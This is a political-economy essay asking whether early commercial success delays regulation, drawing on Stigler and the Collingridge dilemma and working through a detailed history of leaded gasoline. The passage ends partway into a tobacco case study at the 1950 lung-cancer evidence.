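# Does early commercial success of a technology weaken later political will to regulate it?

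## The claim and what would test it

Governments often regulate a technology only after it has become a big business. Political economists and scholars of technology have long suspected that this is partly because early commercial success weakens later political will to regulate. When a product sells widely, makes profits or attracts investment before anyone has established its main harms, its owners, employees and customers come to depend on it, as do the governments that tax it. They all then have something to lose from a strict rule.

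Political will means the readiness of people in power to pass, keep and enforce binding rules despite the drawbacks. The measure is what they do, because speeches take little effort, so a minister who calls for action every year but never introduces a bill has very little political will.

The claim has a weak form, that early commercial success delays or weakens regulation, and a strong form, that it prevents regulation altogether. One rich and growing industry that had to obey a costly new rule is enough to refute the strong form as a general law. Such a case would not refute the weak form, because the rule might have come sooner or been stricter if the industry had been smaller. Testing the weak form requires comparisons between industries, which are harder to find.

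Scholars of regulatory capture, the bending of public rules towards private interests, make a similar distinction. Moss and Carpenter call capture weak when the resulting rules serve the public less well than they could but do no net harm, and strong when the rules leave the public worse off. They suspect that strong capture is far less common. However, their distinction applies only to existing rules, so it doesn't cover cases where a rule never passed.

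### Four ways success could weaken political will

Economic dependence exists when jobs, investors, users or public budgets rely on a technology, so that restricting it causes visible losses. Those losses can affect a legislator in four ways.

Lobbying is the most familiar mechanism. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson explained why concentrated interests, small groups whose members each have much at stake, organise more easily than large groups. A political victory benefits everyone in the group, including those who did nothing to win it, so members of a large group tend to leave the work to others. When the group is a handful of big firms, each can see that its own contribution counts. George Stigler applied this reasoning to regulation in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry that wants something from the state must give a political party votes and resources,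 and he conjectured that a more concentrated industry can invest more in the campaign. A legislator who turns down ten large industries will find all ten working to elect a successor. His example was the US quota on imported oil, which cost Americans $5 billion or more a year in higher prices. He thought a direct and informed vote would have rejected it.

Still, Stigler's theory is an awkward fit for the claim. He held that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit, and he treated burdensome rules as exceptions. (The phrase "regulatory capture" does not appear in his article, though readers now attach it to him; see Carrigan and Coglianese, *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.) The economist Sam Peltzman, writing in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a collection by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues (2022), finds the theory weak on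 how regulation begins. Industries often, perhaps mostly, resist new rules. They resisted the consumer reforms of the Progressive Era, the labour reforms of the New Deal and the social regulation of the 1970s, and they lost, but afterwards they usually won a prominent part in how the new agencies worked. This pattern fits the idea that industries dilute regulation much better than the idea that they prevent it.

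Workers and users matter because they vote and live in many districts. Peltzman saw this in 1971 as a member of a White House committee that wanted more competition in rail and truck freight. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, summoned the committee and told it that most of the 435 representatives had a few truckers and a branch of the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, in their district. The plan failed. Although it would have loosened rules, the mechanism is the same, because people whose income depended on an existing arrangement defended it. But in 1975 Ford, by then president, ordered a new push, and within five years Congress had enacted everything on the 1971 list. Peltzman credits inflation, which made falling freight prices politically attractive, and the billions that Congress was spending on bankrupt railroads.

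Stigler's evidence about users comes from truck regulation. By the early 1930s every US state limited the size and weight of trucks, and the railroads plainly took part in some states. Comparing 48 states, he found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks. Ten more farm trucks per 1,000 agricultural workers were associated with a limit about 336 pounds higher for four-wheel trucks. Farm trucks, the length of rail hauls and the quality of roads together accounted for half of the variation between states in four-wheel limits, but only a quarter in six-wheel limits. These are old correlations, but they suggest that users can shape a rule without a famous lobby. Habit may add to the effect, because people quickly absorb new tools into daily life and then expect better ones, as Thierer observed in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018).

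Tax revenue and economic growth give governments a stake in an industry's success. Stigler listed the heavy tax on whiskey as a burden on distillers, but a treasury that collects such a tax also loses income when people drink less. Hopes of growth can also give governments a stake. In its AI Action Plan of 2025, the US government looked to future growth and warned against "smothering" AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage". Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) criticise this passage in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*. Expected success can therefore have some of the same effect on regulation as achieved success, and a comparison of industries by present sales alone would miss it.

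The remaining way early success could weaken political will is through investments that lose value when rules change. A power station, for example, has few other uses. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described how electricity planners could end up building too many power stations through what he called the hedging circle. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) recounts how planners who feared shortages made high forecasts of demand and built large central plants. Consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, demand rose to meet the forecast, and smaller plants or energy saving then seemed riskier. By then, the owners had invested in plants that would lose value if planners changed direction.

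Firms also invest in know-how, learning over the years how to deal with a particular set of rules and officials. Peltzman thinks this is one reason they prefer the arrangements they have. It may also help explain a puzzle from 1971: neither the railroads nor the companies that shipped goods lobbied actively for a reform that both stood to gain from.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Collingridge gave the best-known account of why technologies are hard to control late, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know the harms exist or are coming and can still change the technology. Early on, change is easy, but nobody knows enough about the effects to justify it. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

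Collingridge used the car as his example, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 the design and use of cars would have been easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in fuel. Decades later the problems were well known, but changing the car meant changing many other things that had developed around it. Collingridge called this entrenchment.

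The argument doesn't depend on lobbying. Rules would come late even in a country without campaign money, because regulators know too little about a technology in its early years, and later so much else is tied to it that changing it is expensive. Commercial success speeds up entrenchment, but a technology that loses money can also become entrenched if public funds support it. Parson (2016) adds politics to the argument in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, noting that by the time regulators know what they want to control, groups with an interest in the technology's survival have formed around it.

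Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can correct, rather than expect better forecasting to solve the problem. If such a decision is wrong, they find out quickly and cheaply, and they can undo it at little expense. In practice that meant small units of production, low fixed costs and keeping several technical options available at once. He treated long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on special infrastructure as warning signs, and studied them in nuclear power, prefabricated high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle.

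Staged AI development means building and releasing increasingly capable AI in steps, and deciding at each step whether to go further. It resembles Collingridge's remedy as long as stopping remains easy, which is less certain once a step has brought in customers, investors and revenue.

Collingridge admitted that making a technology easier to correct involves trade-offs, and Croy's objection starts there. To decide how much correctability is worth having, a developer needs some estimate of how bad the mistakes could be, and Collingridge held that such estimates are impossible in the early days. Nobody in 1908 could have worked out the cost of monitoring city air. Croy makes the more modest proposal that the options under development should always include some that are easy to correct. Croy also doubts that developers ever stay completely ignorant for long. A planner thinking about electric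 cars in 1990 could forecast far more than a car maker in 1908.

Parson makes a related point about pollution, where a new machine may emit a familiar substance whose behaviour chemists already understand. Parson judges that most of the big successes in environmental and safety regulation over the previous forty years were of this kind. Advocates of control often failed in their first attempt or two. Then the activity grew, which made it easier to argue that the harm deserved a rule, while engineers showed that the controls worked at moderate cost. This is a real difficulty for the claim, because commercial growth helped the regulators by adding to the visible harm, even though it also added to the number of people who would lose from a rule.

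Entrenchment may be the result of choices, not a law. Genus and Stirling criticise Collingridge's language about control for sounding deterministic, and put more weight on the power of established interests. Governments cause some of the entrenchment themselves, for instance when they favour one technology with subsidies or tax allowances. Eguiluz and colleagues also trace the dilemma to human decisions and institutions, and deny that it is a constant. The later history of nuclear power supports this view. It was Collingridge's leading case and had all the capital and specialised equipment he warned about, yet Parson counts its operating safety among the successes. Designers and regulators built precaution into the plants and routines, and dread of an accident was so widespread that nobody influential opposed strict control in general. Parson adds that a few decades may be too short a record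 to judge the risk of rare disasters, and that the disposal of high-level waste remains unsolved in countries including the United States.

### Other reasons why rules come late

A late rule alone is not evidence of economic dependence, because at least five other explanations could account for the delay. Each should leave different evidence in the history of a case.

- The evidence may have been uncertain. Nearly all of the hardest environmental disputes of the past half-century, Parson finds, began when scientists identified a new way in which something caused harm, as with smog from car exhaust in the 1950s. Honest disagreement follows for a time. If this is what held up a rule, the rule should arrive fairly soon after the science settles.
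- Firms may have concealed what they knew, or paid for doubt. Parson regards the supposed scientific controversy over climate change as mostly a fabrication by interests opposed to controls. Here the delay should shorten once documents or independent research come out. Profits can pay for concealment, so this explanation overlaps with commercial success, but a failing firm can hide things too.
- Officials may have lacked the legal power to act. A new kind of harm can call for a new statute or agency, and constitutional rights can rule out the obvious remedy however small the industry is.
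- There may have been no substitute, that is, no other product that gave most of the same benefit with less of the harm. A ban then means doing without. In that case the rule should follow the arrival of a good alternative.
- The benefits may have justified waiting. The gains from an innovation are usually immediate and concrete, while its harms tend to be delayed and diffuse. A government that lets people enjoy a useful product while it learns more may be acting sensibly, a trade-off that formal models of the race between learning and lobbying make explicit.

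Real cases mix these explanations. For example, a company that earns well from the old product has little reason to develop a substitute, so the lack of an alternative can be real and still be partly the industry's doing.

### Why the famous cases mislead

At a one-day hearing on leaded gasoline in 1925, many experts warned of damage to health, but the phase-out began only in the 1970s, as Needleman and Gee relate in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. The case is famous because of that delay, and historians have much less to write about when a government regulates promptly after a warning.

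Studying only famous cases of late regulation can be misleading. Suppose twenty industries grew large before their harms were clear, and governments regulated fifteen of them within ten years and the other five only after forty. Historians who study only those five find that every long delay involved a large industry and conclude that size causes delay, although three-quarters of the large industries were regulated promptly. Famous cases can show how often industries that were regulated late were large, but testing the claim requires comparing how often large industries were regulated late with how often small ones were.

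Collingridge's and Stigler's theories both rest on a narrow set of examples. Collingridge worked mainly from nuclear power, the major sources of air and water pollution, and the car, and Parson's review of the following decades is much less gloomy. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, accuses Stigler of generalising from examples that happened to strike him, especially occupational licensing. Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations from 2009 to 2012, offers seven rules as counter-evidence, most of which the regulated parties opposed. In 2014, for instance, the government required rear-view cameras over the objections of car companies, at a cost officials expected to exceed $600 million a year.

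That rules out the strong form as a universal law. It is less effective against the weak form, because Sunstein's list is also selective. It includes rules that a government finished and omits any that an industry stopped at the draft stage or delayed by ten years. Surveys of early warnings across many technologies partly address this problem.

### Five questions for every case

Asking the same things of each technology, the quickly regulated ones included, at least makes the cases comparable.

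1. How large was the industry at the first serious warning? Its sales, jobs and investment at that date are what count. If it was small then and grew while the government hesitated, the delay may have produced the large industry and not the other way round.
2. How long did a binding rule take? A binding rule is one that firms must obey under threat of a penalty. Inquiries and voluntary pledges do not stop the clock. A feeble rule does, but its feebleness counts as dilution.
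3. Who resisted? Firms, unions, users and finance ministries point to different channels. If nobody with money or a job at stake resisted and the rule was still late, economic dependence is probably the wrong explanation.
4. Did a substitute exist, and who stood to sell it? A firm that can profit from the replacement has a reason to change sides.
5. What broke the resistance? It may have been a court, new evidence, a cheaper alternative or a focusing event, meaning a sudden and visible harm or scandal that forces an issue onto the political agenda. In the trucking case it was largely inflation and the cost of bankrupt railroads, neither of which the reformers had arranged.

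The most useful comparisons are between industries of similar size that were regulated after very different delays. If the industry regulated earlier had a ready substitute, the substitute is the more likely cause of the difference. If the evidence and the alternatives were equally good for both, and the industry with more jobs, voters or capital at stake was regulated later, that supports the weak form of the claim.

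## Leaded gasoline, 1921 to 2026

Oil companies added tetraethyl lead to gasoline to stop engines from knocking. It went on sale in the United States in February 1923, four months after a chemist warned the federal government that it could endanger the public. The first national limit based on health came fifty years after sales began, when nearly every American car ran on leaded fuel. But the decisive choice came in 1925 and 1926, when the product was new and the country could still have done without it, so this is not a plain case of a profitable product becoming too big to regulate.

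### Why General Motors chose lead

In a car engine, a piston compresses a mixture of gasoline and air, and a spark then ignites it. The more the piston compresses the mixture, the more work the engine gets out of each gallon. Charles Kettering, the head of research at General Motors (GM), gave three reasons for this at a federal conference in 1925: the mixture burns better, less exhaust stays behind to dilute the next charge, and the hot gases touch less of the cylinder's surface (U.S. Public Health Service, *Proceedings of a Conference*, 1925). He estimated that cars used only about 5 per cent of the energy in their fuel, so there was plenty to gain. But when a driver pushed a high-compression engine hard, for example up a hill, the fuel could burn sixty or seventy times faster than normal. This made a knocking sound and could damage the engine.

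On 9 December 1921, GM researchers under Thomas Midgley in Dayton, Ohio, found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead per gallon of gasoline stopped engine knock. According to Kovarik's *ETHYL* (2005), the amount needed for a gallon cost one cent.

Ethanol, or ordinary alcohol, also worked. In an earlier paper, also called *ETHYL*, Kovarik (2003) reports that three grams of tetraethyl lead per gallon did about as much as a pint and a half of ethanol. Benzene made from coal was another option. Midgley wrote in a 1922 paper that engineers had known for some time that alcohol and benzene reduced knocking, and in laboratory memos he called alcohol the fuel of the future.

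GM preferred lead largely because it promised more profit. In 1923 Midgley calculated that leaded gasoline could capture 20 per cent of the market and earn three cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. Ethanol offered no comparable profit, since any distillery could make it. It also had drawbacks. A blend needed 15 to 20 per cent ethanol by volume, made cold engines harder to start, and could separate if water got into the tank, though Kovarik says small amounts of other additives prevented this. Eugene Ormandy, a British fuel researcher, concluded around 1919 that alcohol could not compete with gasoline on price. The firms therefore had a reasonable case that lead was cheaper, but no basis for later telling the government that nothing else would work.

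Three large companies had a share in the business. DuPont, which owned 38 per cent of GM, made the additive. In August 1924 GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey, now part of Exxon, partnered to sell it through the Ethyl Corporation, under a brand name that left out the word "lead". Some of the people involved thought of lead as temporary. According to a legal history that DuPont prepared in 1936, GM had feared that oil would run out in about twenty-five years. High-compression engines, which lead made practical, could then have switched to alcohol. The discovery of new oil fields in the late 1920s removed the reason to switch.

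### Early warnings and a compromised study

In October 1922, the chemist William Mansfield Clark wrote to the Public Health Service, predicting that lead dust would hang low over busy streets. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) recounts that one senior official wanted experiments, but the director of the responsible division objected that they might take a year and proposed relying on the industry's data instead. When the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked DuPont about the risk, Midgley answered that the question had received serious consideration, although nobody had collected any experimental data.

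The Public Health Service had no money for a study, so GM paid the US Bureau of Mines to do one. The Bureau gradually lost control over what it could publish. Its first agreement, in September 1923, left it fairly free to publish its conclusions. By June 1924 it had to send manuscripts to GM for comment. Two months later Ethyl asked for the right to approve manuscripts as well as comment on them, and the Bureau agreed.

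### Bayway and the bans

Standard Oil made tetraethyl lead at its Bayway refinery near Elizabeth, New Jersey. Between 26 and 30 October 1924, five of the 49 workers in the processing plant died and 35 others developed tremors, palsies or hallucinations, by Rosner and Markowitz's count (Kovarik counts seven deaths). A supervisor suggested that the men had gone insane from working too hard. Midgley washed his hands in the liquid to show reporters that it was harmless, though he had taken a long holiday in Florida the year before to recover from lead poisoning. Journalists then uncovered earlier deaths at GM's plant in Dayton and at a DuPont plant in New Jersey, where the *New York Times* found more than 300 cases of poisoning in two years.

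New York City, New York State, Philadelphia and many other cities and states responded by banning the sale of leaded gasoline. New York City kept its ban for more than three years. Early on, governments had enough political will to regulate. A focusing event led them to adopt binding rules against three of the country's most powerful companies almost at once.

The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines announced that street traffic posed little danger. Scientists attacked the study immediately. The Bureau had exposed animals to exhaust in well-ventilated cages and had not allowed the buildup of lead dust that Clark had worried about. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on lead poisoning, warned the Surgeon General that GM's funding would always cast doubt on a reassuring result.

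### The conference of 20 May 1925

Cumming responded to the alarm by inviting industry, labour and public health experts to a conference in Washington. He told them at the outset that no federal law gave the Public Health Service jurisdiction over the interstate shipment of such a substance, even if it proved harmful. The Service could investigate and inform, but restrictions were up to states and cities. A national remedy therefore depended on the companies' consent, and Cumming said he had been assured that no compulsion would be necessary if the conference found a danger to health.

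Company speakers defended tetraethyl lead by pointing to its future benefits. They said it would save petroleum, which many people expected to run short. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and said that continued development of motor fuels was essential to civilisation. Others argued that every great advance involves some risk and that careless workers had caused their own poisoning. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a group that campaigned for safer workplaces, answered that the additive had been no gift of God to the men who died. The American Federation of Labor also opposed its use.

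Hamilton thought a factory could perhaps control the danger but asked how anyone would control it across a whole country. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded fuel would be in "nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed. By then, he added, people would have bought large numbers of cars. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* (Mielke, 2018) dates this prediction to a speech of 21 April 1925, a month before the conference, though Rosner and Markowitz place it at the conference. The prediction is close to the Collingridge dilemma, which Collingridge published 55 years later. It also weakens Collingridge's example of the car, because by 1925 several people had foreseen the trouble with lead in fuel, and the product was still young enough to abandon.

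Most of the public health officials present disagreed with Henderson and Hamilton. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, said that statistics from large cities gave health officers no grounds for a ban. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department argued that 27 months of sales should have revealed any poisonings. The audience did not know that he was also a paid consultant to Ethyl. Some who were not paid by the companies also wanted to wait. Doctors couldn't yet explain why some people with lead in their bodies showed no symptoms, and many officials thought it unfair to ban a useful product without proof.

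Henderson wanted to reverse that burden of proof. In a letter to an official at the Bureau of Mines, he complained that the authorities had never prohibited anything until it had killed a number of people. He hoped companies would have to show that a substance like tetraethyl lead was harmless before selling it widely.

Alternatives received hardly any attention. The *New York World* reported that organisers had planned to hear from people with rival additives but decided at the last minute that this was outside the conference's remit. The meeting ended after one day, although the Secretary of the Interior had told delegates he expected it to last several. A few months later, Howard wrote privately to Kettering that Standard's own benzene blend prevented knock at least as well as its leaded gasoline.

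The Ethyl Corporation announced that it would suspend production and sales while a committee of independent scientists investigated. The halt lasted more than nine months.

### The report of 1926

Cumming's committee had seven months and studied 252 men in Dayton and Cincinnati. They included 77 drivers who had used leaded gasoline for up to two years, 36 drivers who had not, 57 garage and filling-station workers who handled leaded fuel, and 21 who handled only unleaded. The other 61 worked in two factories with heavy exposure to lead dust. Doctors found some damage to red blood cells but no obvious lead poisoning among the men who drove with leaded fuel or sold it. In January 1926 the committee concluded that there were at present "no good grounds" for prohibiting leaded gasoline, as long as proper regulations controlled its sale and use.

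A study like this could detect fast poisoning in working men, but not a slow effect or an effect on children, whom the committee did not examine. The committee also did not measure the lead in city air. One member estimated it from an Ethyl laboratory test in which 70 per cent of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. Independent measurements in the 1960s found concentrations far higher than that estimate.

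The committee knew its evidence was limited. *Ten myths about leaded gasoline*, an article on the website Environmental History, says many members considered the study "half baked". In its report, the committee warned that much wider use of leaded gasoline might create conditions very different from those it had studied, and that longer exposure might cause chronic disease. It urged Congress to fund further research under the Surgeon General. Congress never funded that research, and sales of leaded gasoline resumed.

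The timing counts against the claim that early commercial success weakens political will. Leaded gasoline had been on sale for barely two years when the conference met, and few jobs or public budgets can have depended on it. During the nine-month halt, cars kept running on other fuel. What happened was due to expected profits and the power of companies already rich from cars, oil and chemicals, not to economic dependence on the product. Hayhurst's private letters suggest how that power influenced people who had doubts. He agreed with a colleague that lead had no place in the human body, but feared that human progress could not continue under such restrictions. He was worried about the prosperity of the nation's industry as a whole, and an additive from a small independent firm would have been much easier to refuse on those grounds.

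### Robert Kehoe and the control of evidence

The industry paid for research because there was no public money for it. From 1925 Robert Kehoe ran this work while serving as Ethyl's medical director, a professor at the University of Cincinnati and the head of a laboratory named after Kettering. Kehoe taught that people naturally absorb some lead, that the body has ways to deal with it, that it does no harm below a threshold and that the public was far below that threshold. He set the threshold at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood in adults and 60 in children, compared with a United States average below 1 today. Doctors used his figures to diagnose lead poisoning until 1980.

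Henderson had wanted companies to prove their product safe, but after 1926 critics had to prove it dangerous. That was nearly impossible while one industry-funded laboratory produced most of the evidence. A Public Health Service official later remarked how unusual it was in medicine for a single small group to do all the research on a subject. Tobacco companies later organised scientific doubt on a larger scale.

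Kehoe was only partly responsible for the uncertainty. According to Mielke, scientists before the 1940s had no instruments sensitive enough to measure the small amounts of lead that mattered. Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came across the problem when lead from the surroundings kept contaminating the samples he was using to work out the age of the Earth. In 1965 he published evidence that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times its natural level of lead. Kehoe reviewed the paper before publication and advised the journal to print it so that others could demolish it. Both men testified at Senate hearings in 1966, where Kehoe said that leaded gasoline was not a public health problem and that there was therefore no need to consider alternatives. Patterson lost research funding, and board members at his university who worked for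 the oil industry pressed his dean to dismiss him.

Wide use also made the harm harder to detect. Before the phase-out, nearly all American children had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, so researchers had almost no children with low levels to compare them with. They could identify the effects of smaller doses only once blood lead had begun to fall. Commercial success therefore did delay regulation in this case, but largely by obscuring the harm, because it funded the research that found leaded gasoline safe and left almost no unexposed children to study.

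### How regulators won when use was near its peak

By the early 1970s American cars were emitting about 200,000 tons of lead a year. Economic dependence alone would have made this the worst time to regulate leaded gasoline, but several things had changed since 1925.

In 1970 Congress passed a new Clean Air Act, which gave federal officials the legal power to regulate lead in gasoline, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was created the same year. Kenneth Bridbord and David Hanson drafted the EPA's lead rule when both were in their first jobs there. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009), they doubt that the government could have regulated lead in gasoline without the new law and agency.

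The car makers' interests had changed too. The Clean Air Act required deep cuts in carbon monoxide and other exhaust gases, and manufacturers settled on the catalytic converter, which turns those gases into less harmful ones. Because lead ruins the converters, car makers needed filling stations to sell unleaded fuel. GM, which had helped put lead into nearly every fuel tank four decades earlier, had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, and in 1970 it announced that it would build cars for unleaded gasoline. The additive makers and refiners then had to defend leaded gasoline without GM, their most powerful former ally.

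The EPA wrote two rules. One ensured that drivers of new cars could buy gasoline with at most 0.05 grams of lead a gallon, when leaded gasoline could contain up to 4 grams. The other, meant to protect health, limited lead in the remaining fuel. Opponents called the health rule unnecessary because old cars would disappear in time. The EPA answered that waiting for people to replace their cars would take too long, and that car makers might yet invent a clean engine that tolerated lead.

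The EPA proposed the health rule in February 1972, tying it to a target for lead in the air. Critics showed that the link between lead in air and lead in blood was poorly established. In January 1973 it proposed a new version that drew on evidence about children swallowing contaminated dirt and dust, and aimed simply to reduce total emissions. The rule then stalled until the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, went to court. On 28 October 1973 judges gave the EPA thirty days to decide.

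The EPA was preparing its rule on leaded gasoline during the Arab oil embargo, when cars queued for blocks at filling stations. Opponents argued that removing lead would use up more oil, and senior executives told Bridbord and Hanson that the rule was politically impossible. Refiners and additive makers predicted large losses and said that as many as 50 refineries might close. A lobbyist offered Hanson a better-paid job. The health, transport and commerce departments opposed the rule, and health officials insisted that there was no firm evidence of harm to the general public. The rule went through partly because John Sawhill, deputy director of the White House budget office, read the evidence and sided with the EPA. The agency issued it on 6 December 1973, aiming to cut lead emissions by 60 to 65 per cent by 1980. Only one refinery, which was small and old, was said to have closed because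 of the lead rules.

Bridbord and Hanson are describing their own success, and they credit much of it to good science and brave managers. Kovarik and Mielke give more weight to the catalytic converter. The two explanations are largely compatible. Because of the converter, filling stations across the country were going to sell unleaded gasoline with or without the health rule, which made it much harder to argue that lead was indispensable. The health rule then made the reduction in lead happen sooner and applied it to cars already on the road.

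Ethyl sued, and in January 1975 a panel of three federal judges set the rule aside. The full appeals court reversed the panel on 19 March 1976 in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, and the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal. The full court accepted the EPA's reading of the Clean Air Act, which let the agency take prudent precautions without irrefutable proof of harm. This was close to the burden of proof that Henderson had asked for in 1925.

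The rule still had to survive the deregulation of the 1980s. Bridbord and Hanson credit Joel Schwartz, who followed them at the EPA, with preventing its reversal. His analyses, which later became the basis for eliminating lead from gasoline, included data showing that blood lead and the use of leaded gasoline had fallen together between 1976 and 1980. Pressure also came from the states. Minnesota's legislature wanted to ban leaded gasoline but found that federal law preempted, or overrode, state law on the matter. It petitioned Congress instead, and after a hearing in June 1984 the EPA ordered a rapid phase-down that took effect on 1 January 1986. Gasoline had contained about 2.2 grams of lead a gallon before 1970, according to *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans* (Cerling, Fernandez and Smith, 2026). Leaded gasoline averaged about 1.0 gram in 1981 and less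 than 0.1 in 1987.

*Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022) reports that average blood lead in the United States fell by more than 90 per cent between 1976 and 1995, as lead in gasoline declined. The share of young children with at least 10 micrograms per decilitre dropped from nearly 80 per cent in the late 1970s to under 5 per cent in the early 1990s. Limits on lead in paint, plumbing and food also contributed, but blood lead followed gasoline lead closely from year to year. An earlier review of 17 studies on five continents found a median correlation of 0.94 between the two. Cerling and colleagues measured lead in hair that families in Utah had kept and found that levels today are about a hundredth of those in the 1970s. Their sample was small, and gasoline accounts for only part of that decline because two large lead smelters near Salt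 Lake City had also closed.

### Answers to the five questions

1. **Size at the first warning.** There were no sales at all in October 1922. The parent companies were already giants, which is why a count of the product's own sales and jobs would miss most of the political weight behind it.
2. **Time to a binding rule.** Cities and states acted within weeks of the Bayway deaths, but their bans did not last. The first national health rule came 51 years after Clark's letter and took effect only in 1976. What failed in the 1920s was the readiness to keep a rule.
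3. **Who resisted.** The manufacturers did throughout, with help from much of the public health profession in 1925 and from several federal departments in the 1970s. Organised labour was on the other side, so the idea that workers defend the product that employs them gets no support here.
4. **Substitutes.** Ethanol and benzene blends existed in 1925, and oil companies, Standard included, were selling some of the alternatives. None of the three partners stood to gain as much from them as from lead. By the 1970s the car makers themselves needed unleaded fuel.
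5. **What broke the resistance.** It took a new law and agency, the catalytic converter, a lawsuit by an environmental group and a favourable court. Bayway was as dramatic a focusing event as any reformer could want, but without federal powers behind it, it produced only local bans and a temporary halt.

These answers rule out the strong form of the claim for leaded gasoline, since the government regulated it near its commercial peak. They support the weak form only in part. In 1973, large sales let opponents of regulation speak for more refineries and drivers, but the government's lack of legal powers and the industry's control of research are enough to explain most of the delay before 1970.

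### The last road sales and aviation fuel

The Soviet Union began removing lead from gasoline in the late 1960s, followed by Japan and the United States. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded gasoline for road vehicles, in 2021. Small piston-engine aircraft still use it.

Aviation gasoline contains the same lead additive that car fuel once did and causes the same harm, but its market is tiny. Americans burned about 180 million gallons of it in 2024, and in 2008 its volume was roughly 0.14 per cent of that of motor gasoline. It has stayed leaded for about forty years longer than American car fuel did, although it should have been the first to go unleaded if the size of an industry mattered most.

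The lack of a substitute explains much of the delay. Many aircraft engines need fuel of very high octane, the measure of resistance to knock, and knocking is far more dangerous in an aircraft than in a car. About 30 per cent of the fleet cannot use the lower-octane unleaded fuels, and those aircraft burn around 70 per cent of the aviation gasoline. Responsibility was also unclear. In 2010 the EPA said that setting an end date for leaded aviation fuel was up to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose head said that regulating lead was up to the EPA. In 2012 the FAA and the industry planned to replace the fuel within eleven years, but they missed that target. Aircraft engine makers have also had no equivalent of the catalytic converter, which gave carmakers their own reason to want unleaded fuel.

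The EPA has since found that lead from aircraft engines endangers public health. Earthjustice's *comments to faa on unleaded aviation gas* cites this finding in warning against further delay. A 2024 law requires the FAA to work with the industry to move piston aircraft to unleaded fuel by 2030. *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here* (Ryan, 2026) describes the agency's final plan, published in July 2026. Leaded fuel is to be phased out by the end of 2030, or 2032 in Alaska, where distribution is harder. The FAA is comparing three unleaded fuels and expects to finish that work in spring 2027. None of the three producers currently supports mixing its fuel with a competitor's, so a pilot could land at an airport that sells a different fuel from the one in the tank. Each aircraft will need at least a new fuel label, revised operating information and a logbook entry, and some will need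 new engine parts.

The FAA has set end dates for the national and Alaskan changeovers but no detailed schedule for either, and its deputy administrator called the timetable aggressive (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Plans Updated Unleaded Avgas Roadmap*). In July 2026 the agency approved 100R, one of the three fuels, for more than 1,200 additional engine models (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Expands Approval List For Swift Fuels' 100R Unleaded Avgas*). But pilots may keep buying leaded fuel even where an unleaded one is on sale. Montgomery-Gibbs Executive Airport in San Diego offers unleaded fuel, yet it sold more than a million gallons of leaded fuel over two years, the most of any US airport (Walsh, 2026, *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales*).

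## Tobacco, 1950 to 2026

Cigarettes were already one of the largest consumer industries in the United States when researchers first produced strong evidence that they cause lung cancer. That makes tobacco a better test of the claim than leaded gasoline, which was still a new product when officials cleared it. Congress then took fifteen years to require a warning on cigarette packs and fifty-nine to give a federal agency general power over what cigarettes contain. It is hard to tell how much of that delay the industry's size caused, because the companies also deceived the public and their customers were addicted.

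### The industry in 1950

The share of American adults who smoked stayed at or above 40 per cent from 1944 to 1974 and peaked at 45 per cent in 1954, according to polls by Gallup (2021). Tobacco taxes brought in $1.33 billion in fiscal year 1950, about 3.4 per cent of the total reported in the Bureau of Internal Revenue's *Annual Report of the Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1951).

The states that grew tobacco were mostly not the ones that raised the most from taxing it. The National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse's *History of Tobacco Regulation* reports that in 1970 North Carolina's growers earned $576 million, while the state collected $13.4 million in cigarette tax. Pennsylvania's growers earned $11 million, and the state collected more than $180 million. The industry could therefore find allies both in farm states and in the treasuries of states with hardly any tobacco farms.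 According to a count in the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy, it also bought about 40 million pounds of cellophane and 70 million pounds of aluminium foil a year for packaging.

### The evidence of 1950

Two studies published in 1950 compared the histories of people with and without lung cancer. In May, Ernst Wynder, a medical student in St Louis, and the surgeon Evarts Graham reported on 684 patients with lung cancer. Among 605 men with types other than adenocarcinoma, 96.5 per cent had been at least moderately heavy smokers for many years, compared with 73.7 per cent of male hospital patients without cancer.

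Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published a more careful British study in September. Their interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients in twenty London hospitals and matched each with a patient of the same sex and similar age who had another illness. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men without it. The risk rose with the number of cigarettes smoked. Doll and Hill estimated that people over 45 who smoked at least 25 a day might be about fifty times as likely to develop the disease as non-smokers.

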